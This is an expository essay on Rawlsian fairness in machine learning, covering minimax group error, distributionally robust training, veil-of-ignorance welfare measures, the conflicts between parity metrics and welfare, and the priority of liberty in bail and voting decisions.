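In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) argue for minimising the highest group error rather than equalising errors across groups. If a model has the same error e for every group, no group's error can exceed e under a minimax model, because a minimax model makes the highest group error as low as possible. Every group therefore does at least as well under the minimax model as under the equal-error model. If some group does strictly better, the equal-error model achieved equality by making extra mistakes about that group.

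Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) prove in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that an equal-error model is also a minimax model if it is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other model has a lower error for one group without a higher error for another. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) uses a similar result in a training method that looks for a solution both balanced between groups and Pareto efficient.

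The argument assumes that people have reason to care about error, which is open to question. It also doesn't always determine which model to choose, because several models can share the same highest group error. Suppose that three groups of equal size have errors of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05 under one model and 0.20, 0.12 and 0.12 under another, and that no model gets the highest error below 0.20. Martinez and colleagues require only that the final choice be Pareto efficient, so both models could qualify. Diana and colleagues break ties by the lowest overall error, which selects the first. Leximin, which Rawls endorsed for such cases, selects the second because its next-highest error is lower.

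### Training as a game

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over everyone in the data, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Minimax training changes how much each group counts. Diana and colleagues describe it as a game between a learner, which trains models, and an opponent, which sets a weight λₖ for each group. They call the opponent the regulator, and others call it the adversary. Each round has two steps:

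1. The learner finds the model h with the lowest weighted error, Σ λₖεₖ(h).
2. The adversary multiplies each weight λₖ by exp(η × εₖ(h)), where η is the step size.

Diana and colleagues start by weighting each group by its share of the data. A group with a higher error then gains weight, so mistakes about it count for more in the next round.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, the first model has errors of 0.10 for group A and 0.20 for group B, and the step size is 1. Group A's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.1, or about 0.553, and group B's becomes 0.5 × e^0.2, or about 0.611. Dividing both by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, gives about 0.475 for group A and 0.525 for group B.

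If the only other model available has errors of 0.20 for A and 0.10 for B, the learner now switches to it, because its weighted error is 0.1475, compared with 0.1525 for the first model. The adversary's next update returns both weights to 0.5, which gives the two models the same weighted error. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the first model, it alternates between the two from then on.

The final output picks at random, for each applicant, from the models produced in all the rounds. In this example it uses each of the two models half the time, which gives both groups an expected error of 0.15, whereas either model alone would leave one group at 0.20. The drawback is that two identical applicants could get different answers.

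With K groups, Diana and colleagues prove that after

T = ln K / (2ε²)

rounds, the lottery's highest group error is within ε of the lowest that any lottery over the same kind of model could achieve. For ε = 0.01, this takes about 3,500 rounds with two groups and about 11,500 with ten, so adding groups is fairly cheap. The groups may overlap, and the finished model does not need to know anyone's group. This matters in fields such as credit and insurance, where the law may forbid using it.

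The proof assumes that the learner can find the exact best model for any set of weights. This is possible for linear regression but generally not for yes-or-no predictions. For those, engineers minimize a smoother substitute for the error, and Diana and colleagues call their algorithm only a "principled heuristic". The guarantee also covers only the training data. The possible gap between errors on training data and on new data depends mainly on the size of the smallest group, and the theoretical margin is roughly seven times as wide for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

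A relaxed version of the algorithm minimises overall error while keeping every group's error within a chosen limit γ. If γ is the minimax value, this is the tie-breaking rule described above. A higher γ gives the worst-served group less protection in exchange for overall accuracy. The relaxed version is also the one to use when limiting a single type of mistake, such as false positives. Minimax alone would be pointless there, because a court could reduce every group's false positive rate to zero by predicting that nobody will reoffend. On the COMPAS data, the model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 0.37 in its worst group. Limiting that rate to 0.05 gave an overall error of 0.39, and limiting it to zero gave 0.44.

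### What the worst-served groups gained

The largest gains came from MIMIC-III, a hospital dataset. Martinez and colleagues used its clinical notes to predict which intensive care patients would die. They divided patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient in fact died. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Method | Worst group | All patients |
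|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 19.0% | 89.5% |
| Sampling all groups equally | 66.8% | 79.4% |
| Minimax training | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| Minimax training, then a correction for equal accuracy | 72.0% | 72.4% |

Ordinary training produced low accuracy for patients who died. Minimax training raised accuracy for the worst group by almost 54 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by about 13 points. The correction for equal accuracy narrowed the gaps between groups, but it lowered overall accuracy by almost four more points and did not improve accuracy for the worst group.

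Minimax training made almost no difference on Adult, a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes. With the same simple type of model, it raised accuracy for men from 80.5% to 81.0% and lowered it for women from 92.3% to 91.9%. Men were the worst-served group in this test, though few people would call them the least advantaged group in the labor market.

Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with an algorithm that equalizes errors across groups. On hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul, grouped by season, both methods produced the same errors for the two hardest seasons, but the equalizing algorithm raised the errors for autumn and winter to the same level. On the COMPAS data, grouped by race and sex, group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325 under minimax training. The equalizing algorithm made every group worse off, with errors between 0.38 and 0.39.

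The COMPAS comparison probably overstates the loss of accuracy from equalizing errors across groups. Diana and colleagues note that one way to equalize errors is to start from a minimax model and add mistakes for the better-served groups. Where that is possible, the common error need not exceed 0.325. Part of the increase to 0.38 may therefore come from the algorithm and type of model used, although this adjustment is harder when groups overlap, as those defined by race and sex do.

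### Counting the two kinds of mistake separately

*Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) splits each group by the true outcome, much as Martinez and colleagues did with the hospital data, because a model may be accurate for a group overall but wrong about most of its members who would repay a loan. It defines the "Rawls classifier" as the one whose highest error across the resulting subgroups is lowest. For two groups of loan applicants, this means minimizing the largest of four error rates: the false positive rate and the false negative rate in each group.

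How one counts mistakes can change the verdict. The table shows the highest error under each of the lender's two programs.

| What counts as an error | First program | Second program | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong decision | 0.20 | 0.19 | Second |
| Rejecting someone who would repay | 0.20 | 0.15 | Second |
| Each kind of mistake, counted separately | 0.20 | 0.20 | Tie |

The programs tie in the last row because both mistakenly approve 20% of the applicants who would default. Leximin would break the tie in favor of the second program, which wrongly rejects fewer people.

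Shah and colleagues also prove that, unless the Rawls classifier gives everyone the same answer, at least one subgroup with a positive outcome and one with a negative outcome share the highest error. If only one of them had it, a slightly stricter or more lenient threshold would lower that subgroup's error while raising the error of others. The two subgroups can belong to different groups, so group A might have the highest false positive rate and group B the highest false negative rate.

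Shah and colleagues aim to fix models that are already in use, because a model's owner may be unable or unwilling to retrain it. Their method keeps the scores or internal features that the existing model computes and changes only the rule that turns them into a decision. It requires only the averages of those features in each subgroup and how they vary together. If the features follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in every subgroup, the method provably finds the best rule of its kind. They report much lower errors for the worst-off subgroups in tests that included a model for detecting toxic comments.

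### When nobody knows the groups

All of these methods need group labels, at least during training. Companies often lack them, and some disadvantages, such as an undisclosed disability, may not appear in any dataset. Without labels, a parity metric is useless because there are no groups to compare. Minimax training can still be possible because high errors are a clue to who is badly served.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind for services such as speech recognition. The researchers treat accuracy as a resource to distribute and call their work a direct application of Rawls. They were particularly interested in his claim that the difference principle is stable over time because it gives the worst-off a reason to support the arrangement. When a service works badly for a minority,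 people in that group have a reason to leave. The company then has less data about the group, and its next model may serve those who remain even worse.

Hashimoto and colleagues show with a simple model that this can happen even from a fair start. A service gives everyone the same number. Group A wants −1, group B wants 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from what they want. The share of users who stay falls as the loss rises, and equal numbers of new users join each group in every round. When the groups are the same size, the number with the lowest average loss is 0, which suits both equally well. But if group A becomes slightly larger by chance, that number moves toward −1, and more members of group B leave. With the retention rate they assume, a small imbalance grows by about 10% in each round.

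Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the highest average loss that can result from reweighting the data within a set limit, rather than the average loss on the data as they are. Suppose the smallest group makes up at least a fraction α of users. If the limit is at least (1/α − 1)² on the scale they use, one permitted reweighting puts all the weight on that group. The highest average loss is then at least as high as the group's own loss, so keeping it low also keeps the group's loss low, even though nobody has identified the group.

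In practice, this means choosing a threshold η, ignoring losses below it, and squaring the amount by which each other loss exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.4, losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.01 and 0.25. The user with the highest loss therefore counts 25 times as much as the one in the middle.

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with two groups of users. In most runs, accuracy for one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of ordinary training but stayed at about 80% with robust training. They then built autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers each used one system to retype tweets in one of the two dialects. For African-American English, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who would keep using the system from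 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. The workers did not necessarily speak the dialect they were typing, and the researchers simulated changes in the user base over time instead of observing them.

This approach protects whoever has high losses, but they may not be the people who need protection. The high losses could come from members of a well-off group with unusual habits, or from mislabelled records. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where people already know which groups have suffered from past bias.

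*Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) offers a partial answer by making the adversary a trained model that finds regions of the data where the learner makes many mistakes and raises their weight. This adversary can only single out people who share a recognizable pattern, so it should be less prone to giving extra weight to scattered labeling errors. However, the pattern it finds may still have nothing to do with disadvantage.

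### Comparisons with simpler methods

Much of the benefit of minimax training may be available with a smaller loss of overall accuracy. In the hospital test, sampling all eight groups equally achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement for the worst group and reduced overall accuracy less. Martinez and colleagues found a similar pattern with photographs of seven types of skin lesion, treating each diagnosis as a group. They used the Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. The worst group's score was 1.38 with ordinary training, 0.64 with equal sampling and 0.56 with minimax training. The average score over all images worsened from 0.31 with ordinary training to 0.41 with equal sampling and 0.49 with minimax training.

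In the income data, equal sampling did not help the worst-served group, and minimax training barely helped. On the German loan data, minimax training raised accuracy for women from 70.7% to 72.5%, but the results varied by five to seven points between splits, so the difference could easily be chance. Another method, which used applicants' sex when making predictions, reached 73.5% with even more variation.

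*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for fair machine learning, reports that for some models minimax training gives results indistinguishable from those of ordinary training. This can happen when a large model fits its training data perfectly. Every group's training error is then zero, so minimax training has nothing to correct, even if the model's error rates on new people later differ widely between groups. According to earlier research that *OxonFair* cites, existing minimax methods reach practically the same accuracy and differ only in speed. If so, the choice of algorithm matters much less than the choice of groups and of what counts as an error.

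The evidence that low training error carries over to new data is stronger for large groups than for small ones. In two tests, Diana and colleagues held back a quarter of the data from training. On the bicycle data, each season's error was nearly the same on the new data as in training. On a dataset of internet connections, the highest group error rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0029. But their results on COMPAS and the other datasets about people come from the same data they used for training. Groups in such datasets are often small, and a low training error for a small group is weak evidence that the model will be accurate for new members of that group.

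### A price cap that helps buyers and seller

The studies so far measure how much protecting the worst-served group reduces accuracy. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) show that in pricing, protecting that group may involve no loss. They study a seller who estimates how strongly two groups of customers react to prices and then charges each group the price that seems most profitable.

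Minimax training would change nothing here, because the seller estimates each group's reaction separately and already has the lowest possible error for both. It can matter only when groups share a model, so that helping one may hurt another. Equalizing the errors does change prices, but the direction is unpredictable. If one group's demand is harder to predict, the seller has to deliberately worsen its estimate for the other group. That group's price falls if the new estimate overstates its sensitivity to price and rises if the estimate understates it. Either error satisfies the parity requirement. If software picks between them at random, buyers lose on average as the seller begins to equalize errors.

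Elmachtoub and colleagues then apply a Rawlsian rule to the prices themselves by capping the highest price that any group pays. In one of their examples, the product costs nothing to make and the second group's true demand at price p is 1 − 0.25p, so the most profitable price is 2. Because of an estimation error, the seller believes demand is 1 − 0.232p and charges about 2.16. The table shows how a cap of 2 would affect this group. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay.

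| | Without a cap | With a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| Seller's profit | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.425 | 0.500 |

The first group pays about 0.98 either way, so the cap makes nobody worse off. Lowering the cap below 2 would help buyers further but start to reduce the seller's profit. The seller would still earn at least as much as without a cap until the cap fell below about 1.84.

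The result depends on the seller having set the higher price too high. If the seller had estimated demand correctly, or had set that price too low, any cap that lowered it would have reduced profit. A regulator would need some evidence of overcharging before promising a seller that a cap won't reduce its profit. The cap also protects whichever group pays the highest price. In the example, that group is less sensitive to price and could well be the richer one.

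## The case for judging algorithms by welfare behind a veil of ignorance

Minimax training protects the group with the highest error, but an error rate is a poor guide to how well off people are. Some mistakes help the people they concern, such as a low risk score for a defendant who goes on to reoffend. Supporters of a welfare approach would instead measure how an algorithm's decisions affect people's welfare, then choose the algorithm that someone would want without knowing which of those people they would be.

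Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that engineers already use a welfare measure without noticing it. Economists often define social welfare as a weighted average of people's utilities. Accuracy is the special case in which everyone has the same weight and gets a utility of 1 from a correct prediction and 0 from a wrong one. In one example, a school trains a model to pick the students whom extra help would get through a final exam. The most accurate model maximizes the number of successes but ignores how much each student would gain from passing. Parity constraints do not fix this, because they can equalize benefits between groups but cannot express the total benefit.

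### From predictions to benefits

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, ask engineers to imagine being born as one of the people their model will evaluate, without knowing which one. Their first example compares four models that give different benefits, such as predicted salaries, to five people. The last column of the table shows the results of their welfare formula.

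| Model | Benefits | Average | Lowest | Welfare (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.996 |

If bᵢ is the benefit to person i, the formula for n people is

W = (1/n) Σ bᵢ^α

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person behind the veil dislikes risk. At α = 1 they care only about the average. At lower values, an extra unit of benefit matters more to someone who has little. With α = 0.5, for example, raising a benefit from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 1.5 times as much utility as raising one from 1.2 to 1.3.

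Models A and B have the same average, and the formula ranks A higher because it is more equal. The formula also ranks D above A, although a measure of inequality alone would rank A higher. Four of the five people are much better off under D, and the fifth loses only 0.02.

If the difference principle applied to these five people, it would select A, because the lowest benefit is 0.80 under A and 0.78 under D. Heidari and colleagues call their approach Rawlsian because it uses a veil of ignorance, but their formula lets a large enough gain for some people outweigh a loss for the worst-off. The formula still belongs to a wider family that includes maximin. The utility of a benefit b becomes ln b at α = 0 and −b^α when α is below 0. As α falls without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. In this example, α would have to fall to about −64 before the formula ranked A above D.

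The family has a mathematical justification. Economists have proved that a continuous welfare measure must belong to it if the measure meets four conditions:

- It rises when everyone gains.
- It does not depend on who gets which benefit.
- It ignores people whom a choice does not affect.
- It gives the same ranking if every benefit is multiplied by the same number.

For α below 1, moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one also raises welfare, as long as the transfer does not reverse their positions.

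To apply the formula to a real model, Heidari and colleagues need a benefit for each combination of prediction and true outcome. When the model predicts a number y and higher predictions are better for the person, they use ŷ − y + 1, where ŷ is the prediction. An exact prediction is then worth 1, and a flattering one is worth more. For COMPAS, where the favorable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend, they use these values:

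| Defendant | Predicted to reoffend | Predicted not to reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Will not reoffend | 0 | 1 |
| Will reoffend | 1 | 1.5 |

These benefits measure what people get relative to what they supposedly deserve, not how well off they are. A defendant jailed on a correct prediction that he would reoffend gets the same benefit as a harmless defendant who goes home, even though the second would score far higher on an index of primary goods.

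### Welfare as a constraint on training

Heidari and colleagues do not train models to maximize welfare alone. They minimize prediction error, subject to a floor τ on welfare:

minimize the model's loss, subject to W ≥ τ

This problem is convex if the loss is convex and the benefit is a linear function of the prediction, as it is in both cases above. Standard software can then find the best solution without stopping at one that is only better than its close neighbors. The jump from a score to a yes-or-no decision breaks convexity, so for COMPAS the researchers applied the floor to a scaled version of the score instead of the decision.

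They tested the method on 5,278 defendants from the COMPAS data and on Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 American communities and their violent crime rates. They also measured individual fairness, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues' standard that similar people should get similar predictions. The table shows the results as they raised the welfare floor.

| Measure | COMPAS | Communities and Crime |
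|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fell | Fell |
| Inequality of benefits | Fell | Fell |
| Gaps in error between groups | Fell to zero | Fell, but one of the two did not reach zero |
| Gap in average prediction between groups | Fell to zero | Fell, then rose again |
| Violations of individual fairness | Fell to zero | Fell, then rose again |

Accuracy also fell further when they assumed more risk aversion.

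The improvements on COMPAS are less impressive than they look, because a high enough welfare floor makes the model predict that almost nobody will reoffend, and gaps between groups disappear when everyone gets the same prediction. On the crime data, the model met high floors mainly by adding a constant to every prediction. Heidari and colleagues prove that if a linear model can predict perfectly and τ is above 1, the best solution adds τ^(1/α) − 1. With α = 0.5 and τ = 1.1, every prediction rises by 0.21, so the gap between two groups' average predictions does not change.

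Without the accuracy requirement, the formula would give everyone the most favorable prediction, because the veil covers only the people the model judges. Someone who might be any of the defendants would want the court to release them all, but someone who might also be the victim of a later crime would not. Heidari and colleagues accept that their measure leaves out the harm that releasing a high-risk defendant could do to society. Accuracy has to serve as a proxy for everyone else's interests, and the choice of τ determines how much weight those interests get.

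### Thinner veils

Rawls's veil hides much more than that of the economist John Harsanyi, whose chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances but not which person they will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Rawls's veil "thick" and Harsanyi's "thin". Rawls wanted the thick veil because existing institutions shape what people want and have. If many people in a segregated society hold racist preferences, a chooser who takes all preferences as given may approve racist laws. An engineer who imagines being a random person in a dataset is behind a thin veil too, and takes as given whatever unequal schooling or policing produced the data.

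These veils differ in how much they hide. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that just being in a dataset can reveal a lot, for instance that someone has been in prison or wants a high-interest loan. People behind his veil know this and how the model's designer measures harm, but they could be any individual in the data. Minimax group fairness assumes a veil that hides even less, where people know how each group fares and only their own group membership is hidden. This standard applies maximin between groups and a simple average within them, so a person with a very high loss gets no special protection if the rest of their group does well.

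Rigobon proposes a formula that covers everything from the average loss to the highest individual loss:

L = (1/λ) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(λℓᵢ)]

Here ℓᵢ is the loss of person i, and λ is the risk aversion of someone who might be any of these people. Suppose one model gives three people losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1, and another gives each of them 0.6. When λ is close to 0, L is roughly the average loss, so the unequal model scores better, with 0.4 against 0.6 (lower is better). At λ = 5, the unequal model's score rises to 0.78, and the equal model scores better. As λ grows without limit, the unequal model's score approaches 1, its highest loss. Training works in a similar way to the minimax game, because people with high losses get more weight. At λ = 5, the worst-off person in the unequal model gets about 98% of the total weight.

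In tests on five datasets with simple models, a higher λ clearly reduced the highest individual loss on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, but raised the average loss. It made little difference on the datasets about bank marketing, incomes and credit card defaults. On COMPAS, a higher λ also made the average losses of racial groups more equal, but by increasing them. More complex models could often lower the highest individual loss on COMPAS without raising the average, so the trade-off was partly due to the limits of the simple model.

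Like the methods that work without group labels, maximin over individuals can protect a mislabelled record. It also departs from Rawls's focus on representative people. Rigobon assumes that society already meets Rawls's requirements on liberty and fair equality of opportunity, but he doubts that real societies do.

### When maximizing welfare produces parity

In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) tested whether parity metrics roughly maximize welfare when an institution, such as a university, can select only a fixed number of people. An engineer's choice between parity metrics and welfare measures would matter less if they did. The paper uses the same family of welfare measures as Heidari and colleagues, but its parameter runs in the opposite direction. A value of 0 gives the sum of utilities, 1 gives the sum of their logarithms, and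 infinity gives maximin.

Suppose a university has one place left. One applicant has a utility of 3 and would gain 1.2 from the place, while another has a utility of 1 and would gain 1. If risk aversion is set to 0, the university should choose the better-off applicant, who gains more. If it is set to 1, the university should choose the worse-off applicant, whose log utility would rise by ln(2/1), or about 0.69, compared with ln(4.2/3), or about 0.34, for the other.

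In one scenario, members of a disadvantaged group gain somewhat less from selection than other people, and the institution selects 60% of all applicants. Statistical parity maximizes welfare when the parameter is about 0.83. When it is 1, the value with the most support in the literature, the institution should select a larger share of the disadvantaged group than of everyone else, so statistical parity can do too little for that group.

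Statistical parity can also harm the disadvantaged group. In another scenario, selection would harm a third of that group, as when a family takes on a mortgage it cannot repay and loses its home. If the institution selects more than two-thirds of all applicants, no value of the parameter supports statistical parity, because equal rates would mean selecting some of the people whom selection harms. Chen and colleagues chose all these numbers for illustration, so their results show that parity and welfare can coincide, but not how often they do.

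### Liang and Lu's two designers

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, Liang and Lu (2024) ask whether someone behind a veil of ignorance could have chosen the usual parity rules. They compare two designers who each choose an algorithm. D is the algorithm's decision about a person, and Y is the fact it is meant to predict.

The parity designer first rules out every algorithm that violates a chosen parity metric and then picks the most accurate of the rest:

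maximize E[v(D, Y)], subject to the parity metric

Here v is any measure of accuracy and E is the average over the population. The metric can be equalised odds, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or statistical parity.

The welfare designer imagines not knowing which group they will belong to:

maximize Σ p_g φ(U_g)

In this formula, p_g is the share of the population in group g, and U_g is the average utility of its members. The function φ rises with utility, and the more it flattens at higher utilities, the more the designer dislikes the risk of landing in a badly-off group.

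Suppose an algorithm gives two groups of equal size average utilities of 1 and 4. The table shows the utility that the welfare designer would consider equally good if both groups had it.

| φ(u) | Equally good utility for both groups |
|---|---|
| u | 2.50 |
| √u | 2.25 |
| −1/u | 1.60 |
| −1/u¹⁰ | 1.07 |
| Limit as the exponent grows | 1.00 |

The first row is the utilitarian case, in which only the average matters, and the last is the Rawlsian case, in which only the worse-off group matters. If another algorithm would give both groups a utility of 2, a designer with either of the first two functions would reject it, and a designer with any of the others would choose it. Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about which function a rational person behind the veil would use, but Liang and Lu's argument works for either.

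### A treatment that one group usually needs

Liang and Lu's main example is a hospital that must decide whom to treat. Half of its patients belong to group A and half to group B. The treatment is needed by 80% of group A and 20% of group B, and the algorithm's only input is the patient's group. A patient's utility is 1 if they need the treatment and get it, or don't need it and don't get it, and 0 otherwise.

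If the hospital treats a share q_A of group A and a share q_B of group B, the average utilities are

U_A = 0.8q_A + 0.2(1 − q_A) = 0.2 + 0.6q_A

U_B = 0.2q_B + 0.8(1 − q_B) = 0.8 − 0.6q_B

The welfare designer can maximize each group's average utility separately by treating everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Both groups then have an average utility of 0.8. No other rule gives either group more, so the designer's attitude to risk makes no difference.

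This rule violates equalised odds as badly as possible, because the true and false positive rates are both 100% in group A and 0% in group B. The algorithm cannot tell which members of a group need treatment, so it treats the same share of those who do and those who don't. Both rates therefore equal the group's treatment rate, and equalising them across groups requires treating the same share of each group. If that share is q, the groups' utilities are 0.2 + 0.6q and 0.8 − 0.6q. These add up to 1, so the worse-off group can never have more than 0.5.

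| Rule | Group A | Group B | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all of A and none of B | 0.8 | 0.8 | Violated |
| Treat everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | Satisfied |
| Treat a random half of each group | 0.5 | 0.5 | Satisfied |
| Treat nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 | Satisfied |

Manski (2025) notes in *What is the general Welfare?* that if groups respond differently to a treatment, a health system cannot equalize both their treatment rates and their health outcomes. In this example, treating everyone equalizes the treatment rates but leaves group B with a quarter of group A's utility.

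More aversion to inequality can widen the disagreement. If the parity designer treats everyone, a utilitarian values the result as highly as 0.5 for both groups, 0.3 less than the welfare designer's rule. By Rawls's standard, the result is worth 0.2, so the shortfall doubles to 0.6.

Allowing a small violation of equalised odds does not resolve the disagreement either. If the hospital may treat up to 10 percentage points more of group A than of group B, the best it can do for the worse-off group is 0.53. This maximum rises with the permitted gap, but it reaches 0.8 only when the permitted gap is 100 points, which is equivalent to having no parity requirement.

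The example makes two strong assumptions. The first is that giving someone a treatment they don't need is as bad as failing to treat someone who is ill. If the treatment were nearly harmless, so that a patient who got it unnecessarily still had a utility of 0.9, treating all of group B would raise its average from 0.8 to 0.92. The welfare designer would then treat everyone, which satisfies equalised odds. This happens whenever the utility of an unnecessary treatment exceeds 0.75. The second assumption is that group averages determine who is worst-off. Group B's average of 0.8 includes the 20% who are ill and get no treatment, and they might take priority under a different definition of the worst-off.

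The other assumption is that the algorithm's only input is the patient's group. If it also had the results of a perfect diagnostic test, it could assign treatment to exactly the patients who need it, which would give everyone a utility of 1 and satisfy equalised odds. The conflict therefore comes partly from poor information, and a hospital might do more good by paying for a test than by choosing between the two rules.

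People's utilities are often harder to learn than their diagnoses. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes asking people how much a correct prediction is worth to them. Because people have a reason to exaggerate, the method has them bid in an auction, then trains a model to maximize the total value of its correct predictions. A Rawlsian should be wary of these bids, because they may depend on what people can afford as well as on what they need.

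### How general the disagreement is

Liang and Lu's Proposition 1 extends the result beyond the hospital. For any parity designer (with any accuracy measure and any of the four metrics) and any welfare designer (from utilitarian to close to Rawlsian), there is some population for which they choose differently. To prove this, Liang and Lu construct a population like the one in the hospital example, where the algorithm sees only the group, and make the groups' needs so different that the welfare designer treats everyone in one group and no one in the other. With so little information, all four metrics require equal treatment rates.

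The proposition shows that the designers disagree about at least one population, but not how often they would disagree in practice. If 80% of both groups needed the treatment, for instance, treating everyone would maximize welfare and satisfy equalized odds. Liang and Lu think one disagreement is enough because supporters of each approach present it as a general account of fairness. They conclude that parity rules need a justification other than the veil of ignorance, and leave open whether there is one.

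The proposition also requires that people with different needs want different decisions. This is true of medical treatment, and of loans if defaulting leaves borrowers worse off than being refused. It is not true of the benefits that Heidari and colleagues used for COMPAS, where every defendant does better with a favorable prediction. A welfare designer who counted only those benefits would release everyone, which satisfies all four parity metrics. For bail, welfare and parity therefore conflict only when something else limits releases, such as the interests of possible victims.

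Liang and Lu end with a framework that includes both designers:

maximize φ(E[v(D, Y)]) − h

The term h is a penalty for unfairness. For the parity designer, it is infinite if an algorithm violates the metric and zero otherwise. For the welfare designer, v is the utility of a decision and

h = φ(Σ p_g U_g) − Σ p_g φ(U_g)

which is the amount of welfare lost because utility differs between groups. In the hospital, treating only group A gives both groups 0.8, so the welfare designer's penalty is zero, while the parity designer's is infinite. Treating everyone reverses this. The parity designer's penalty is zero and, if φ is the square root, the welfare designer's is about 0.04. Other choices of h would give standards between these two, though Liang and Lu do not recommend any particular one.

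### Race in medical predictions

Doctors face a choice like the hospital's when they decide whether a risk calculator should use a patient's race. According to Manski, leading institutions now recommend leaving race out, and major medical centers have stopped using it to predict kidney disease. Critics of race-based calculators argue that race mostly stands in for social and economic conditions, and that using it may direct care toward white patients.

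In the hospital example, removing the group label would leave the algorithm with no information, so it would have to treat both groups at the same rate, and the worse-off group could again have no more than 0.5. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, prove a more general result for cases where a regulator controls the inputs and someone else builds the most accurate algorithm from them. They call inputs group-balanced if the best algorithm for each group is more accurate for that group than for the other. Banning the group label makes matters worse under every way of weighing accuracy against equality that they consider if the permitted inputs are group-balanced, but it can help if they are not.

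Manski takes a similar view of medicine. If doctors know how likely each outcome is, using more information about patients can raise average welfare but never lower it. He adds that a predictor associated with an illness is useful even if it does not cause the illness. But both arguments depend on data that measure patients' needs correctly. Liang, Lu and Mu cite research showing that health care costs predict the needs of white patients better than those of black patients, so a calculator that uses costs to measure need could mislead doctors even if it includes race. People behind the veil of ignorance could also care about more than accuracy, and Manski notes that researchers do not know how much accuracy patients would give up to reduce racial disparities.

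## The case that liberty and equal opportunity come first

Minimax training and the welfare approach both reflect Rawls's concern for the worst-off, but they leave out the two requirements he ranked above it, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. If his ordering applies to algorithms, an engineer has to know what kind of good a model distributes before deciding whether maximin is the right rule.

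Writers on fair machine learning often skip this step. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on how to justify the metrics in AI impact assessments, quotes both of Rawls's principles but treats the second, which covers opportunity and economic inequality, as the most relevant to algorithms. In *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, Leben (2020) discusses a risk score for parole. He treats correct and mistaken predictions as something to distribute between black and white prisoners, and considers maximin as one of the rules for doing so. But a parole decision determines whether someone goes free, and Rawls ranks liberty first.

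### What the priority of liberty rules out

Pretrial detention takes away the freedom of people who have not been convicted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom of the person among Rawls's basic liberties, so his first principle governs detention.

Suppose a court can use one of three risk scores that each prevent the same number of assaults. Group B is the poorer group.

| Risk score | Harmless defendants detained, group A | Harmless defendants detained, group B | Extra spending on group B |
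|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized | 20% | 20% | None |
| Cheap | 10% | 25% | Job training |
| Improved | 10% | 15% | None |

If the job training is valuable enough, group B could be better off overall with the cheap score than with either of the others. Someone who applied the difference principle to a single index of freedom and income would then choose the cheap score. Rawls's first principle rules that score out, however good the training is, because it compensates for unequal liberty with money.

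The improved score is also unequal, but Rawls might accept it. Richard Arneson's *Equality of Opportunity*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Rawls allows even unequal restrictions of liberty if they strengthen the whole system of liberties and are acceptable to the people with less liberty. Group B has more freedom under the improved score than under the equalized one, so its members would have little reason to object. The priority of liberty therefore does not require equal error rates, which a court could achieve by detaining everyone. A form of maximin can still apply to bail if only gains in liberty count.

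Rawls's list of basic liberties includes freedom from assault, so victims have liberties too. A court may therefore weigh a defendant's freedom against other people's safety, but not against the cost of running a jail. This concedes a lot to defenders of detention, and it makes it very important to predict violence accurately.

Voting is a clearer case. If a program picks names to remove from the electoral roll and makes more mistakes about one group, no gain in income or services can make up for that group's lost votes. Policing is more mixed, because stops and arrests can violate the freedom from arbitrary arrest, but a model that sends more patrols to a neighborhood may also protect its residents from assault. Both effects concern basic liberties, so the comparison falls under the first principle.

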